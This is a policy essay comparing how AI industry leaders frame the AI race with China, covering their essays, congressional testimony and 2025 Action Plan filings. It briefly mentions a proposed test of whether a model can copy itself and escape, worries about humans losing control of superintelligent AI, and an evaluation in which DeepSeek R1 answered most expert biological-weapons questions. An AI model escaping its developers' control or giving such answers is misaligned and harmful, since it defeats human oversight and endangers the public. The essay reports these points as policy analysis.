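In July 2026 Hassabis turned these views into a proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The essay describes an intense "commercial and geopolitical race" in which capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's understanding of them, but it doesn't mention China or democracy. Hassabis asks the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. At first, developers would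 voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market, whatever their country of origin and whether or not their weights were open. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, which Amodei's June plan doesn't provide for.

The plan's main weakness is that it depends on access to the American market. A Chinese developer that sells mostly at home could ignore both the tests and the slowdown. Hassabis hopes the American body will lead to shared international standards, but he doesn't explain why Beijing would accept rules that began in Washington. If Chinese models really are only months behind, a slowdown without China that lasted more than a few months would use up the American lead.

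A critic could also point out that Google can afford a slowdown better than its rivals, because advertising pays for much of its research, while OpenAI and Anthropic need their AI revenue to keep growing. Industry would fund most of the new body, and the leading developers would help design its first tests. Even so, the proposal is better evidence of Hassabis's beliefs than the 2025 post, because it would let outsiders delay Google's own products and fits what he had been telling different audiences for well over a year.

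### Zuckerberg's argument for open models

Zuckerberg published his essay on open source on July 23, 2024, two days before Altman's op-ed, and ChinaTalk set the two arguments side by side. Both men wanted the United States to lead, but Altman wanted to protect American models from theft and Zuckerberg wanted to give his away. Zuckerberg's argument has four steps:

1. America's advantage in AI comes from decentralised and open innovation.
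2. Closing the models wouldn't keep them from China, because its spies are skilled, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies have poor security.
3. Closed models would therefore end up with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups, universities and small businesses went without.
4. The United States should instead build a strong open ecosystem, with its leading companies working closely with the government and its allies.

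The second step most needs defending. Even if China could steal any model, theft takes time and sometimes fails, whereas an open release reaches everyone on the first day. Security can also improve, and Altman asked for better security in the same week. Zuckerberg's third step is stronger, because researchers and small firms lose something when they can't inspect or modify a model. Whether open release favours America depends on how much its developers gain compared with China's, and Zuckerberg estimates neither. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had already adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's family of open models.

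Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's commercial interest. He wrote that Meta's business wasn't selling access to models, so giving Llama away didn't reduce its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had depended on Apple's. A free model also puts pressure on companies that charge for theirs. His candour makes the essay more trustworthy, but these commercial reasons were enough to justify releasing Llama without any rivalry with China.

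### Meta's retreat from open weights and its return

A year later Zuckerberg published Meta's short letter *Personal Superintelligence*, which mentions neither China nor democracy. It promises everyone a superintelligent assistant, and contrasts this with unnamed companies that it says want to automate all valuable work and leave people living on "a dole of its output". It also says that superintelligence will raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) compared this with his statement a year earlier that open source was necessary for a good future.

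Meta became more closed. According to Jewish World Review, it hired a new research team and prioritized proprietary models it could charge for. These included Muse Spark, which Nukta says Meta introduced in April 2026.

Meta then changed course again. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that on August 10, 2026, the company released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models that can run on a laptop. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) says Meta also promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

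Meta's retreat from openness in 2025 is the most informative of these changes. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument implied that closing American models would hurt the United States and do nothing to stop China. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 should have strengthened that argument, since a Chinese company was now giving away a strong model that American developers might adopt. Meta instead became more cautious about giving away its own models. Safety is a possible reason, and the one given in the letter. But Meta was also preparing to sell access to its models, which removed the commercial reason for openness that Zuckerberg had given in 2024.

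The return in 2026 is harder to interpret. Nukta reports that by then Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had released cheap, advanced open models that were forcing American firms to cut prices. A company would want American alternatives to these models if it worried about Chinese influence, but also if its own paid models were struggling against OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

### What Zuckerberg asked for in 2026

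Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words, *The Future is for Everyone*, with the release. In a section on American leadership, he says the countries leading in AI will determine how far democratic values, prosperity and security prevail. He wants the leading systems to "encode our values" and thinks the best way to achieve this is to distribute those systems widely.

Like Amodei, he says export controls on chips have slowed foreign developers and should continue, but he agrees with Amodei and Altman on little else. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models. He defends distillation, which Amodei wants to stop, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He also wants the government to relax limits on training data and help power plants and data centres get built faster. Most of this would help Meta, which buys chips, builds data centres and has to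 catch up with competitors whose models it could learn from.

His claim that countries like China bring more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity online "every other week" is doubtful. That would be at least 26 gigawatts a year, but China has lately approved only about ten reactors a year, most a little over one gigawatt each. China is building power plants much faster than the United States, so his general point holds, but the error exaggerates the case for his request.

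Zuckerberg's geopolitics is also in tension with the rest of his philosophy. He argues that no single superintelligence can be trusted and that safety comes from a balance of power, with many people, companies and AI systems checking one another. Among states, however, he wants America and its allies to lead. He might reply that a balance among free people depends on free countries being stronger than authoritarian ones. That position is coherent, but it needs the democracy-versus-autocracy claim as a separate premise, because the balance-of-power argument alone seems to support having several roughly equal states.

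Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, rejects the approach. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to arrange a pause.

### The cost of a month's delay

Hassabis and Zuckerberg agree that the American lead is short but disagree about whether releases should wait for outside review. Hassabis would let a standards body examine models for up to 30 days before release. Zuckerberg says even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable" and that delaying American releases by a month could put the country's lead at serious risk. He would rather give the government early versions of a model during training, so that officials could prepare without holding up the public release.

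The damage from a 30-day review is probably smaller than Zuckerberg suggests. If every model came out a month late, the American schedule would move back by one month. The delays wouldn't add up, because developers could keep working during the review. Chinese companies that learn by copying released models would also have to wait longer to copy them, and Zuckerberg says that competitors absorb innovations within months.

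The developers would still lose sales from a month's delay, since customers could choose a Chinese model in the meantime. The delay is therefore more clearly a commercial loss than a geopolitical one. A slowdown in development, however, would directly reduce the American lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

The two-month figure is also a problem for Zuckerberg's older argument. If two months are that valuable, it matters a great deal whether China gets a model on the day of release or has to steal it later. He could avoid the problem by openly releasing only models that are no longer the most advanced, which is roughly what many companies do, but the 2024 essay doesn't make that distinction.

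### Musk from 2023 to 2026

Musk was at first the most optimistic of the five about China. On July 12, 2023, the day he unveiled xAI, he held a public discussion with Mike Gallagher and Ro Khanna, two members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Edgerton reports that Musk described China as "on Team Humanity" and said that Beijing was definitely interested in an international framework for regulating AI. On a recent visit to China, he had warned senior officials that a digital superintelligence might take over their country. He thought the warning had worked, and NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* quotes his reason: "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence."

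This is close to Tegmark's view that governments would restrain AI out of self-interest. Gallagher doubted that China had ever played a constructive role in global institutions. He thought China's leaders would not slow down much even if they took the warning seriously, and that Xi Jinping would use AI to cement totalitarian control.

China published binding rules on generative AI the next day, so Musk was right that Beijing was willing to regulate. But the regulator had issued a draft in April, before his visit, and the rules mainly concern the content and security of services offered to the public. They provide little evidence about whether Chinese leaders feared superintelligence.

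Musk admitted in the discussion that he had "some vested interests in China", where Tesla has a large factory, and called himself "pro-China". This was a bold thing to say to the chairman of a committee set up to confront the Chinese government, but Chinese officials could hear it too, and Tesla needs their goodwill.

Musk explained xAI's purpose without mentioning any country. He said he would pause superintelligence development if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic. Instead, he would try to build a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI that would find humanity too interesting to destroy. He also said that struggles between nations would come to seem parochial by comparison.

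By August 2025 Musk was calling China xAI's toughest competitor because of its electricity supply and hardware manufacturing, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI challenge* (2025). In January 2026 he predicted that China would "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power for AI and would eventually solve its problems with chips, investingLive reports. That month he told an audience at Davos that American companies would soon be making more chips than they could switch on, Fortune (2026) reports.

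Musk made the argument at length in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said that without breakthrough innovations in the United States, "China will utterly dominate." He reasoned that China has about four times as many people, that they work harder on average, that the country refines about twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined, and that its electricity output would soon be three times America's. None of the other four leaders makes as strong a claim about the race, but in that part of the interview Musk never mentions China's political system or explains why it would be bad for China to win.

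When Collison asked whether the United States should ban more exports, Musk described China's strength in manufacturing and didn't ask for any new bans. He wanted the government to remove obstacles to electricity supply, such as tariffs on solar equipment, and doubted that it could do much else. His solution was humanoid robots and AI data centres in space. Tesla is developing the robots and SpaceX builds rockets that could launch the data centres, so his companies would sell most of what he thinks America needs.

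His attitude to rival companies has been just as changeable. In the same interview he mocked them as "revenue maximizing corporations" that call themselves labs, shortly before saying that AI able to do a person's computer work would give xAI access to trillions of dollars of revenue. In May 2026 his AI business made a deal with Anthropic, and in June Google bought computing power from SpaceX, according to Stratechery. On an August call with investors he again treated AI as a contest between companies, comparing SpaceX's rocket scientists to the Yankees playing a Little League team (Sataua, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*).

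### Whether they simply believe different things

Each leader's version of the rivalry suits his business, but much of the variation could come from differences in belief rather than calculations about profit. Parekh compared the top risks named by prominent people in AI and found that most of the Americans named loss of control, while Zuckerberg named concentration of power. These beliefs lead to different views of China. Hassabis thinks nobody yet understands advanced AI well enough, and an American lead doesn't solve that problem, so he looks for agreement among countries. Zuckerberg thinks safety comes from distributing AI widely, so he sees delays and closed models as dangers.

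Musk told Patel that he doesn't expect humans to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are. If he's right, the AI's values matter more than which government was ahead when it was built. That belief would explain why he talks so little about democracy, even without Tesla's business interests in Shanghai.

A leader's business interests are hard to separate from his beliefs, because people tend to found or join companies that suit their beliefs, and running a company for years can change what a person believes. Musk was building rockets and electric cars long before he warned about Chinese electricity, so his businesses may have grown out of his beliefs about what matters. The most useful cases are those where a leader's interests and stated beliefs changed at different times.

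Hassabis does fairly well on that test. He kept calling for international cooperation while Google moved closer to the American military, although he didn't prevent that move. Musk's record is mixed. Tesla kept its Shanghai factory throughout, so the factory alone can't explain why he went from predicting cooperation to predicting Chinese domination. China's progress could explain the change, but so could his growing need to sell investors on robots and data centres in space.

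Zuckerberg's position on open weights is the hardest to explain by belief alone. He had cited Chinese competition as a reason for openness, but he became more cautious about openness just as that competition was getting stronger and Meta wanted to charge for its models.

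## Testimony to Congress

A legislator's question can move a witness from biological weapons to Taiwan, so we learn little from counting how often a witness mentioned China. It is more useful to know whether the witness raised China in the opening statement, volunteered it later, or was answering a legislator who had already named it.

The fullest records come from 2023, when Altman and Amodei each testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, both wanted Congress to regulate AI.

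### Altman in May 2023

Altman spent most of his opening statement on May 16, 2023, describing OpenAI's products and safety testing. He suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above a certain capability level. Near the end, he said that developers had to build powerful AI "with democratic values in mind" and that this made American leadership critical. This was a milder version of the democracy-versus-autocracy claim in his op-ed fourteen months later. He named no rival, although Hawley had mentioned China minutes earlier (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

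Altman also volunteered a view on international rules after Senator Dick Durbin asked another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, how a global authority could regulate AI fairly. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent, and argued that the chip supply chain gave the United States enough power to set standards that other countries would have to work with. Altman wanted to use that power to bring other countries under common rules, whereas Amodei has since argued for using it to keep China behind.

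China came up in two of Altman's exchanges with senators. Lindsey Graham got him to agree that China was doing AI research, then said that a world organisation would fail unless it dealt with China. Altman replied that some set of controls had to have "global effect", without naming China. When Peter Welch later asked what could go wrong with a new AI agency, Altman said it could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", or burden startups and open-source developers. He was already making his 2025 argument in 2023, but only as a caution about a policy he supported.

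Altman's answer about a pause is better evidence of how little he relied on the race with China at that time. Musk and thousands of others had signed a letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Hawley asked whether Altman agreed. Altman said that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed period of time, and that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5. He didn't argue that China would keep going. Blumenthal, who had no AI company to defend, made that kind of argument himself, warning that adversaries were "moving ahead". An executive who used China mainly to fend off restrictions would probably have mentioned it in response to Hawley's question.

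Altman was much more specific about licensing. He told Graham that OpenAI had been calling for it, and agreed that an agency should be able to take a licence away. When John Kennedy asked for concrete rules, Altman proposed an agency to license work above a certain scale of capability, tests a model must pass before release (such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape), and audits by independent experts. Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should be. Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to base the threshold on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents.

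Five weeks later, Altman (2023) repeated the position in writing in *Questions for the Record*, supporting "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. He compared this to the licences that governments require in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He didn't mention China. His replies to Kennedy and Durbin contain identical paragraphs, which suggests that licensing was an agreed company position and not something he improvised to please Graham.

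Christina Montgomery, IBM's witness, disagreed with Altman and said she didn't think the country needed a new agency. Her position was harder to hold at the hearing than his, and Graham told her he couldn't understand how she could say that.

### Amodei in July 2023

Ten weeks later, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. The immediate ones included bias and misinformation, and the most distant was that autonomous systems might threaten humanity. He asked senators to concentrate on the next two to three years, when AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Anthropic had studied this risk with biosecurity experts for six months and found that existing systems could supply some of the specialist knowledge missing from textbooks, but "incompletely and unreliably". His warning that later systems might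 supply all of it was a forecast based on extending the trend.

Amodei named no country in the statement, but he made a geopolitical argument unprompted. He asked why anyone who thought the risks so severe would build AI, and gave three reasons. One was that if the United States gave up AI, it would hand the technology's power to "adversaries who do not share our values". The others were that AI has benefits and that a company at the frontier is better placed to develop safety techniques. As in his later essays, the point about adversaries doesn't explain why Anthropic in particular should build AI.

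His first recommendation was to secure the supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the trained models on companies' servers. He wanted strict cybersecurity standards for firms like his own. He also wanted the law to require new models to pass safety tests before release. He acknowledged that this might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development, which he said "may be a necessary outcome". He considered the two policies complementary because controlling the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room" to regulate its own companies strictly without losing its lead.

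Amodei's argument in 2026 that denying China chips could buy time for safety was therefore at least two and a half years old. His call in October 2024 for the democracies to scale quickly looks more like the exception. The testimony also shows that he was interested in controlling chips long before DeepSeek's success. But the government had already imposed its first broad controls on China by then, so he was supporting an existing policy.

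Hawley brought up China during questioning, asking whether the United States should limit or ban components made there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Amodei said he didn't know much about that question and worried more about American technology ending up in the wrong hands, for instance if someone stole a trained model. Hawley then asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production. Amodei agreed that the island was a "hot spot". He later added, unprompted, that chip production was moving to the United States too slowly, since some very dangerous uses of AI might be two or three years away and new factories might be five to seven years away.

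Blumenthal asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist testifying beside Amodei, named Britain. He had visited China's leading AI institutions a month earlier and thought that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat, because Chinese developers were mostly building inferior copies. But he had also attended an awards ceremony for China's top 50 AI startups, and said that about 40 of them had state security as their main customer. His testimony gave some support to Amodei's later fears about repression, but little to the claim that the United States was in a race with China in 2023.

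### Altman in May 2025

Altman next testified on May 8, 2025, to the Senate Commerce Committee under its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz. Fortune (2025) describes a hearing about beating China to dominance in AI, before "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers". The other witnesses came from AMD, which makes chips, and from Microsoft and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power. OpenAI buys a great deal of computing power, so all four companies stood to gain if data centres were built faster.

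The committee had made China the subject, so Altman's willingness to discuss it shows very little about his motives. When Cruz asked how close China was, Altman said American models were the best in the world but their lead wasn't long. He also said the cost of AI would eventually converge on the cost of energy, which made power plants and data centres necessary to keep that lead. He sounded more confident in his Politico interview seventeen months later. The lead may have grown by then, but saying it was short was also more useful to him at the hearing, where he was asking for infrastructure.

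Altman warned the committee against ill-considered rules that would slow America down. Tech Brew (2025) reports that senators asked how requiring government approval before release would affect the country's chances in a global race, and that he called such a requirement "disastrous". The question was close to a leading one. In 2023, however, he had told senators that he wanted an agency with the power to withhold permission.

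### Clark and the House China committee

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified in June 2025 to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". In his opening remarks, Clark accepted that America had to win the AI race, but said it also had to get safety right.

In his written answers from September, *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) reported that Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, which specialists had rated as concerning, to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. The model refused 4, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. Chance alone would produce gaps that large only a few times in a hundred, so DeepSeek's safeguards were probably weaker. The Claude models answered about half of the questions, although Representative Haley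 Stevens had written in her question to Clark that Claude "consistently" refused such requests. Clark also wrote that the R1 models lacked capabilities that would create materially new risks to national security.

Clark wrote that R1 had "temporarily" narrowed the American lead from 18 months to 6. In the same answer, he estimated that the updated R1, released in May, was about six months behind in most areas that Anthropic tested. So by his own estimates, the lead had not recovered four months later.

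His most urgent request concerned the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and that the Trump administration had recently agreed to license for export. Clark argued that its fast memory made it excellent for inference (running a trained model), and cited an estimate that it outperformed the more tightly controlled H100 by 20% at this. He wrote that access to the H20 would let Chinese companies train and deploy leading models in "weeks rather than years". His evidence supports the claim about deployment much better than the claim about training, because training depends more on raw computing speed, and the H20 is far slower than the H100 by that measure. He offered better evidence when he cited reports that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

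Clark could oppose H20 sales without displeasing a committee that exists to confront the Chinese government, but doing so meant criticising a recent decision by an administration that was also an Anthropic customer. Some of his other requests would have brought Anthropic business directly. He proposed giving every federal worker an AI assistant, approving whole families of models at once instead of each new version, and letting agencies buy directly from AI companies. All 18 intelligence agencies already used Anthropic's government models. Faster adoption may well serve national security, but a witness with purely commercial motives would have made the same requests.

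On safety rules, Clark asked for less than Amodei had in 2023. He wanted Congress to strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation so it could test foreign and American models. But he wrote of "encouraging" American developers to include safeguards, and described Anthropic's arrangement with the centre as voluntary. When Stevens asked whether Congress should consider guardrails or licensing for open-source models, Clark repeated that the government needed the capacity to test them and took no position on licensing.

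### Hearings since then, and the other companies

The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Altman has continued to make his "democratic AI" argument and to oppose prior approval in later appearances before Congress. The article gives no dates or quotations from those appearances, so it is evidence that his position on approval lasted, but not of what he says when senators press him on it.

Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk have set out their views on China mainly in essays and interviews and at public events. Musk spoke with two members of the House China committee in July 2023, but not at a hearing or under oath. That September he, Zuckerberg and Altman attended a closed Senate forum on AI. Zuckerberg testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2024 about children's safety online. The best-known testimony about Meta's dealings with China came from a former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams.

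The table sets out the four hearings that bear most directly on the framing.

| Date | Witness | Main danger named | Use of China | Principal request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Altman | Serious harm from increasingly powerful models | Named once, as a risk of overregulation | Licensing agency and tests before release |
| July 25, 2023 | Amodei | Biological attacks within two to three years | Unnamed "adversaries" in his statement; Hawley raised China | Secure supply chain and mandatory tests |
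| May 8, 2025 | Altman | Rules that slow American companies down | Subject of the hearing | More infrastructure and no approval before release |
| June 2025, with written answers in September | Clark | Chinese access to chips, and Chinese models with weak safeguards | Subject of the hearing | Tighter export controls and government capacity to test |

### Altman's change of position on licensing

Altman's two positions partly conflict. He could consistently support a narrow licence and think that a broad system of approvals would be disastrous, because licensing a company differs from approving each model, and in 2023 he wanted licensing only for future systems, with smaller developers exempt. But he had also told Kennedy that models above the threshold should have to pass specific tests before anyone could deploy them, with an agency to ensure compliance, which amounts to approval before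 release. And by May 2025 OpenAI had released models considerably more capable than GPT-4, so the future systems he had wanted to license were arriving.

Altman may have changed his mind about the balance of risks. In 2023 he already saw a danger that regulation would let China move ahead, and Russell's testimony suggests that this danger was then fairly small. It looked much larger after DeepSeek released R1, so someone with the same values could sincerely have supported licensing in 2023 and opposed it in 2025. This explanation is less convincing because more capable models also strengthened his original reasons for licensing. A person weighing both risks might have proposed a faster or narrower system, as Hassabis later did with his 30-day review. Altman had also made the race his main theme in the July 2024 op-ed, six months before R1.

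Commercial interest explains some of Altman's preferences in both years. He told the subcommittee in 2023 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, so a licence requiring such testing would have demanded little extra of the company. Marcus warned at the same hearing that burdensome rules could "keep out the little players". Altman was also far more enthusiastic about licensing than liability. When Hawley proposed a new federal right to sue AI companies, Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue, and agreed only that clearer laws would be good. In his written answers he warned that overly strict liability could lead companies to censor their products. These preferences suit a leading company, which could obtain a licence more easily than its competitors but would attract the most lawsuits.

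Some of Altman's testimony is evidence against that reading. He asked senators to put the regulatory pressure on OpenAI and Google and to spare startups, which a company trying to shut out small competitors would not want. He also told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI, although a chief executive can want his company to win without owning any of it.

OpenAI's interests also may not have changed enough between the hearings to explain its reversal. The company already had a strong interest in speed in 2023. On the day of the first hearing, Axios (2023) observed that AI companies said they wanted smart regulation while "all moving as fast as they can". But supporting a licence then carried little risk because Congress was nowhere near requiring one, and by 2025 OpenAI had more competitors and more to lose from a delay.

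The change of audience best fits the timing of Altman's shift. In 2023 he supported licensing before a subcommittee whose leaders wanted regulation, and in 2025 he opposed prior approval before a committee that wanted to win the AI race. Party alone doesn't account for the difference, since Graham, a Republican, was the senator who had pressed hardest for licences. The new administration also favoured lighter regulation, and OpenAI depended on its goodwill for infrastructure and permits. But OpenAI was already resisting some binding rules before Donald Trump's election, when it opposed a California AI safety bill in August 2024.

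Anthropic's leaders faced the same change in Washington, and they also asked the government to require less in 2025 than in 2023. This makes it more likely that the political setting affected both companies. But Clark didn't call mandatory testing harmful, and in June 2026, under the same administration, Amodei again asked for tests that models would have to pass before release. Altman was still opposing approvals that July. The political setting can explain why he stopped asking for licensing in 2025, but not why he remained opposed after Amodei resumed asking for mandatory tests.

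## The 2025 AI Action Plan submissions compared

The comments that AI companies sent to the White House in March 2025 allow a fairer comparison than the testimony of Altman and Clark, who spoke to committees with different subjects and sympathies. Anthropic filed on March 6, OpenAI and Google filed on March 13, and Meta filed in time for the March 15 deadline. All four answered the same request from the same officials, less than two months after DeepSeek released R1, so most of the differences between the filings come from the companies themselves.

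### The government's vocabulary

NITRD, the federal office that published the responses, says the plan is meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) noted that officials had also made clear they wanted to beat China. In February, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

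Companies that want something from officials tend to repeat the officials' words. All four filings contain the word "dominance". Even Anthropic, whose chief executive had proposed a coalition of democracies five months earlier, hoped that America would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries". A sincere company and a purely commercial one would both have written this way, so the vocabulary provides almost no evidence of motive. The points each company added without prompting, and those it left out, are more useful.

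xAI appears not to have filed. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, list sixteen large technology companies that did, and xAI isn't among them. They add that Tesla, Musk's car company, sent nothing. NITRD published 10,068 responses, so a filing under another name is possible. But Musk was a senior adviser to Trump that spring and could reach the White House without writing to it, so outsiders can infer little from his company's apparent silence.

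The table compares the four known filings. OpenAI's row comes from Lehane's letter, Anthropic's from Anthropic (2025) and Google's from its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Meta did not publicise its filing at the time (Meyer, 2025), but it gave a copy to the technology newsletter Platformer, whose *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes from it. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarises Meta's requests.

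| Company | Opening claim | Rival named | Democracy or autocracy | Main requests | Requests that rest on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American AI built on democratic principles can prevail over the Communist Party's AI | China, throughout | "Democratic AI" against "autocratic, authoritarian AI" | Preemption, wider exports to friendly countries, fair use, infrastructure, government adoption | All five |
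| Anthropic | Powerful AI will arrive during this administration and is a critical national asset | China, on testing and chips and in the conclusion | Authoritarian regimes, only in the section on energy | Testing, tighter chip controls, laboratory security, 50 gigawatts of power, government adoption, economic monitoring | Chip controls, and partly testing |
| Google | America leads, but "our lead is not assured" | China, only on patents | Neither; "American values" instead | Energy, lighter export rules, research funding, preemption, fair use, government adoption | Patent review, in part |
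| Meta | Open models are the foundation of American leadership | China and DeepSeek | Warns of "authoritarian values" in Chinese models | No limits on open models, federal use of them, an order on fair use, relief from state rules | Chiefly open models |

### OpenAI's five strategies

Lehane connected all his proposals to China, some much more convincingly than others. On preemption of state laws, he counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. He proposed protecting companies from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models if they volunteered to work with the federal government on testing and security. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed the previous September.

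Lehane argued that state laws benefit China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. The same is true of federal laws, so his argument counts against binding rules in general, and the federal arrangement he proposed in place of state laws was "purely voluntary".

Lehane wanted to amend the Biden administration's January 2025 AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced chips. He would have kept the tiers, moved many more countries into the top one and abolished national caps on computing power. China and a few countries aligned with it would have stayed in the bottom tier. He also suggested extending the existing ban to chips used for large-scale inference and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Altman was criticising chip controls by October 2026, although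 OpenAI had been open to stricter ones in 2025.

Lehane described the goal of this policy partly in sales terms, calling the whole world apart from China and its few allies the "total addressable market". American allies would qualify for the top tier, as would other countries that committed to democratic AI principles and could keep chips from leaking to China. These criteria don't require elections, so an autocracy allied with Washington could apparently qualify. This suggests that "democratic AI" had more to do with whose technology a country buys than with how it chooses its government. Lehane's possible security conditions for data centres in top-tier countries included bans on Huawei's chips and on Chinese models that create privacy or security risks, and some of those models compete with OpenAI's.

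His infrastructure proposals included tax credits, loans, government guarantees, a law to speed up power lines and pipelines, and special zones with faster permits. In those zones, a national security waiver might exempt projects from federal environmental review. He warned that hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds would go to projects backed by the Communist Party if the United States moved too slowly, but he gave no evidence that investors were choosing between American and Chinese data centres. He also mentioned China's ability to build quickly, which is a better reason for the proposals. But guarantees would move some of the risk of OpenAI's expansion from its investors to taxpayers.

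On government adoption, Lehane complained that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. He suggested a faster route for companies that met criteria such as being incorporated in the United States and having their own model in the top 20 of a recognised test. OpenAI would easily meet both, but a small firm that builds on someone else's model would fail the second. He also asked the government to fund custom models for classified work. China's military use of AI is a plausible reason for that request, but it is hard to see how faster chatbot adoption by civilian agencies would affect who leads at the frontier.

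### Whether the race is "effectively over" without fair use

Fair use is a doctrine in American copyright law that allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission. Whether it covers the training of AI models was a matter for the courts in early 2025, and OpenAI was a defendant in several of the cases. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies have no fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". His argument has four steps:

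1. Chinese developers will train on copyrighted works whatever American law says.
2. Without fair use, American developers couldn't train on them.
3. A developer with much less data will fall behind for good.
4. America would therefore lose, and democratic AI with it.

The first step is plausible, but the second is wrong as it stands, because without fair use a developer could still buy licences, as OpenAI had already done with News Corp and other publishers. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller, made this point in their comment to the White House. Licences for millions of works would be expensive and slow to negotiate, and some owners would refuse, but Congress could reduce the cost, for instance by setting a standard fee. The newsletter Platformer called the idea that America would immediately lose if it had to pay for data "absurd". Its writer disclosed that he co-hosts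 a podcast at The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, and that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

Lehane's own letter casts doubt on the third step. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If I = k log R, then halving the resources R lowers intelligence I by k log 2, and one doubling restores it. Google wrote in its filing that the computing power required for training had historically doubled every six months. So even if losing copyrighted works were as harmful as losing half of all resources, American developers would fall back by about half a year. That would be serious, since the lead may be only six months, as Clark estimated later in 2025, but a single setback of that size would not end the race.

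This calculation is crude because computing power can only partly replace data, and because well-edited books and journalism may improve a model more than their share of the text would suggest. Lehane could reply that the loss would grow as Chinese developers gained access to new works every year. Even so, the evidence he gave is far too weak to support "effectively over".

His actual requests on copyright were mild. He asked the government to oppose foreign copyright rules that slow American firms, to assess how much data those firms can use, to open up more public data, and to monitor lawsuits and weigh in where necessary. Meta went further and asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on public data is fair use.

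Google asked for much the same protection as OpenAI without mentioning China. It argued that exceptions to copyright let AI learn from published work without significantly affecting the owners, and spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations. Google has as much reason as OpenAI to worry about Chinese competitors, and it wrote to the same officials on the same day. The case for fair use evidently doesn't depend on China, and avoiding these negotiations is reason enough for a company to want it.

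### Anthropic's six areas

In its filing, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI, which it defined much as Amodei does, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It therefore asked the government to prepare in six areas, three concerning national security and three concerning prosperity.

In the first of these, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for dangerous capabilities, and to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that had begun such tests. It cited, among other evidence, its own finding that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even from someone with clearly malicious intent. But it conceded that R1 had no capabilities that directly threatened national security. Anthropic also wrote that if evidence shows critical risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. None of the other three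 companies asked in its filing for a comparable obligation on itself. But because Anthropic's request was conditional, it was weaker than the one Amodei made to senators in 2023.

Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because the company presented AI risks to the administration as national security problems. The comparison is fair, since Anthropic was asking for tests it had long wanted for safety reasons, in terms this administration might accept. The filing is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic still wanted the tests, but poor evidence of how much it worries about China.

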